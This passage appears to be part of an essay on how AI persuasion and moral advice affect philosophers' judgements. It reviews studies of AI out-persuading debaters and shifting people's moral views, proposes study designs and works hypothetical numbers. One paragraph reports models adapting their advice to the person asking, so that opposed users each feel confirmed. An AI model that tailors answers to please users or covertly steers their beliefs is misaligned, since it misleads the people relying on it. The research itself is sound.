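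AI's skill at persuasion seems to depend heavily on how much it writes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In one, AI systems competed with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to change people's minds about British policy. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A philosopher who spends a week on an AI's argument can check more of it than someone in a 14-minute chat, but the AI can also write more in that week.

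AI can also move people towards either of two rival moral theories. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas. A week later, each participant discussed the same dilemmas with a chatbot that always argued either from moral rules or from overall well-being. Both chatbots had a large effect, moving people towards the theory they argued from. Two weeks later, with no further contact, participants' judgements still leaned the way their chatbot had pushed them. If one of these theories is right where they conflict, one group moved further from the truth, and its new opinions also lasted.

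None of these researchers tested philosophers. Philosophers' training may help them resist a clever argument, though it did not protect them from question-order effects.

### Whether people weigh moral advice or defer to it

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to distinguish deferring to advice from weighing the reasons it gives. In the first study, 189 people read AI-written advice on six dilemmas, such as one in which a man has promised to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer who will pay $300. The advice was equally persuasive whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to a man with a doctorate in philosophy, although participants rated the man as more trustworthy.

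The second study, with 490 people, tested whether an adviser's past performance mattered. The AI first gave some participants sensible advice and others nonsense, such as solving a problem at work with daily interpretive dance. Those who had seen the nonsense trusted the AI much less, but its advice on the final dilemma changed their judgements as much as it changed the other group's.

The third study suggests that people were deferring to the AI, although the earlier results seem to suggest that they were responding to reasons. The AI told 663 people to take the selfish option and gave good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. A recommendation without reasons moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale, and adding good reasons made no detectable difference. Absurd reasons, such as that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated, moved people 6.9 points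 away from the selfish option. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it.

That reading is plausible, but the message without reasons did restate the dilemma, including the $300 offer. The extra money is the main reason to break the promise, so some participants may have weighed a reason they already had. The study also had no group that answered twice without advice.

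In other studies too, people's trust in AI advice didn't match its influence on them. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), which covered 6,896 people in 12 countries, found that people trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones but still shifted their judgements towards the AI's advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), some of the 572 participants decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity. Those who discussed the decision with an AI found their adviser much more trustworthy and convincing than those who discussed it with a person did. Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. So researchers can't measure deference by asking people how much they trust AI.

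Knowing the source affects how people rate advice. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used dilemmas from a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Before seeing any advice, people said they would rather consult a human expert than an AI in 72.6% of cases. Other participants compared Appiah's advice with GPT-4's. They preferred Appiah's 53.2% of the time when they knew who had written each piece and 46.3% when they did not, which suggests that disclosing the source raised the preference for his advice by about seven points. The 72.6% figure is hard to compare with these results because it measures which adviser people wanted, not which advice they found more useful.

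Philosophers may distrust AI in a similar way. If so, some would reject good arguments because of their source, which would also weaken the evidence from their verdicts. If half the panel rejected everything the system defended, the overall acceptance rate would be 35% for true claims and 20% for false ones. Acceptance would still be 1.75 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one, because only the independent judges would accept anything, but a rejection would be much weaker evidence than before.

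### How much AI systems echo philosophers

Conversely, an AI model that learned from philosophers' writings may only be echoing them when it agrees with them.

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, show how closely a model can reproduce philosophers' opinions. They used a survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 to 100, and had GPT-3.5-turbo impersonate each of the 535 people. The prompts for physicists gave only facts such as field and years of experience, while those for philosophers gave their position on scientific realism. The model's average ratings differed from the human averages by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. The model could not have memorised the results, because OpenAI released it before the survey appeared.

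The model was much worse at reproducing individuals' answers. Its ratings varied less than people's and usually clustered around a middle value, whereas people's ratings were often at the ends of the scale or spread evenly along it. On an evenly divided question, a model that always gave a moderate answer would match the average without representing anyone's view. Still, even a weak and now outdated model could approximate the average view among philosophers of science, so when a model's output matches a popular view in philosophy, this may show only that the view is popular.

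Consulting several models helps less than it seems to. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) surveyed eight models from six companies on 119 positions, covering topics such as human nature, knowledge and the purpose of life. All eight gave the same answer on about half of the positions. Lopez-Sola and colleagues warn that the models are "not independent draws", because they share training data and methods. If the correlation between each pair of models' answers is 0.5, eight models count as fewer than two independent ones under the effective-number formula.

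Models only partly echo the human text they learn from, because companies then train them further. In a second survey, about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The version trained only on text mostly answered within the normal human range. The version with further training rated the world as less good, safe and alive than people usually do. So when a model's answer differs from what philosophers think, the difference may come from a point they missed or from the developer's further training.

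Models also adapt to the person asking. When Maier and colleagues asked their AI adviser directly how to split the £97, it allocated everything to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as human advisers' suggestions. A physicalist and a dualist could each discuss consciousness with the same system and conclude that it had confirmed their view.

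A model's support for a view is better evidence when the model is unlikely to be repeating other people's opinions. If it defended a view that few philosophers had held, and did so no matter who asked, it would at least not be repeating the majority. A new argument would be even more useful, because philosophers could examine it and ignore where it came from.

### Study designs that separate judgement from deference

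Researchers can separate the routes to agreement by controlling what philosophers see and when. The table lists six ways of doing so.

| Design | What it isolates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Record philosophers' views before they see the AI's argument | How many change their minds, and in which direction | Why they change; some may also stick to an answer because they have already given it |
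| Hide who wrote the argument | The effect of trusting or distrusting AI | Persuasive skill, which needs no name attached; some readers may also recognise AI's style |
| Have AI argue equally well for both sides | How far acceptance depends on which side the AI takes | Whether the two cases really are equally good |
| Plant known errors in AI arguments | How carefully philosophers check | False premises that nobody can yet identify as false |
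| Keep a group that does not use AI | Changes that would have happened anyway | Influence that reaches this group through colleagues and journals |
| Test everyone again some weeks later | Lasting changes of mind, as opposed to going along with the AI for the moment | Whether the lasting belief is true |

Planted errors are the closest philosophy comes to questions with known answers. Researchers could insert an invalid step, a misreported theory or a counterexample that fails, then tell some readers that an AI system wrote the text and others that a colleague did. If philosophers caught fewer errors when they thought the AI wrote the text, they would be relying on the system to have checked its own work. But a philosopher who caught every invalid step might still accept a false premise about consciousness, and no one could plant that error without already knowing that the premise was false.

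The group without AI is becoming harder to maintain, because AI has helped write some of the papers in the journals philosophers now read. Researchers could still withhold a specific new argument from some philosophers until the study ended.

### A worked example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers ask 1,000 philosophers whether a traveller survives when a machine destroys the traveller's body and builds an exact copy on Mars. Half say yes. The researchers then divide all 1,000 at random into five groups of 200. One group reconsiders the question without AI. The other four read an AI-written case for or against survival, and only some of these philosophers are told that an AI wrote it.

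| What the group read | Share who then say the traveller survives |
|---|---|
| Nothing by AI | 52% |
| Case for survival, with AI named as its author | 74% |
| Case for survival, author hidden | 66% |
| Case against survival, with AI named as its author | 31% |
| Case against survival, author hidden | 39% |

The side an AI argues for changes philosophers' acceptance by 43 points (74 − 31) when they know an AI wrote the case, and by 27 points (66 − 39) when they don't. The other 16 points come from trust in the source. Even with 1,000 philosophers, the 16-point figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, so a smaller study could easily miss the effect.

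The 27 points could come from philosophers weighing the arguments or from the AI's persuasive skill. They don't necessarily reflect a failing by the philosophers, because reasonable people also move towards a view when they have heard only the case for it. But they show that agreement would be poor evidence of progress if the AI had argued for only one side. A survey would have found 74% agreement on survival if the AI had argued for it, and 69% agreement on the opposite answer if the AI had argued against it.

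A lopsided result would be more interesting. If the case for survival raised acceptance to 75% and the case against left it near 50%, with the author hidden both times, philosophers would apparently find the case for survival much stronger. That would be some evidence for survival, to the extent that philosophers judge such arguments well. It could also mean that the AI wrote a better case for the side that philosophers defended more often in its training texts. The researchers could ask supporters of each view to improve their own side's case and then repeat the study.

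### Whether philosophers should ever defer to AI

Some ethicists would welcome deference to a system that judged better than people do. Landes and colleagues cite proposals that range from correcting users' biases to handing over moral decisions completely. Clay hopes to extend the Pensatura system from questions about AI research to policymaking and medicine, where people often have to act before they can work out the philosophy themselves. Most people already defer to physicists, so defenders of deference can ask why people should treat a system with an excellent track record differently.

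The difficulty is that a system can earn its record only on questions people can check. Suppose a system answers 95 of 100 such questions correctly. Suppose also that we think there is an even chance that its skill carries over to the big questions, where it would be right 90% of the time, and an even chance that it would only be guessing there. The chance that it is right about a big question is then:

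(0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.70

If the system is equally likely to err in either direction, the 70% gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, compared with 1.75 for an independent philosopher on the panel. So even someone with serious doubts could reasonably give the system's opinion some weight. But further successes on checkable questions would not raise the 70%, because we would expect them whether or not the skill carried over.

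People would also have to defer because of the adviser's track record, and the experiments suggest they often don't. The absurd advice in Landes and colleagues' second study did not make the AI less persuasive. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who learned the right answer after each conversation followed the advice 67% of the time when the adviser had always been right, and 21% of the time when it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Philosophers get no such feedback on the big questions, so they would need someone else to record how often an AI is right on the questions that can be checked.

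Opponents of deference object that it defeats the purpose of philosophy even if the AI system is right. Weinberg, introducing Clay's account of Pensatura, doubts the "answer-based conception of philosophy" behind it. The objection is strongest in ethics. Something seems wrong with believing that eating meat is immoral solely on an ethics professor's word. Landes and colleagues list several of philosophers' explanations for this: people who defer do not develop their own moral understanding, they contribute less to their community's moral thinking, and their convictions are not authentically theirs.

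These are good reasons for people to think for themselves about how to live. They are weaker reasons for a legislator deciding on prison sentences, because prisoners would suffer from her mistakes and gain little from her moral growth. They are also not reasons to think that the system's answer is false. Many people seem more willing to consult an AI than to let it act for them. When Park and colleagues asked participants which AI adviser they would use for new tasks, 12% of choices were for no adviser when participants would only consult the AI, compared with 38% when it would act on their behalf.

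Even defenders of deference need some philosophers who refuse to defer, because otherwise nobody would notice if the AI system began to go wrong. These philosophers could be a small minority, as long as surveys reported their answers separately. Suppose 900 of 1,000 philosophers defer to the system and the other 100 judge its claims independently of it and of one another. About 70 of the 100 would accept a true claim and about 40 would accept a false one, which is an obvious difference. Across all 1,000, acceptance would be 97% for a true claim and 94% for a false one.
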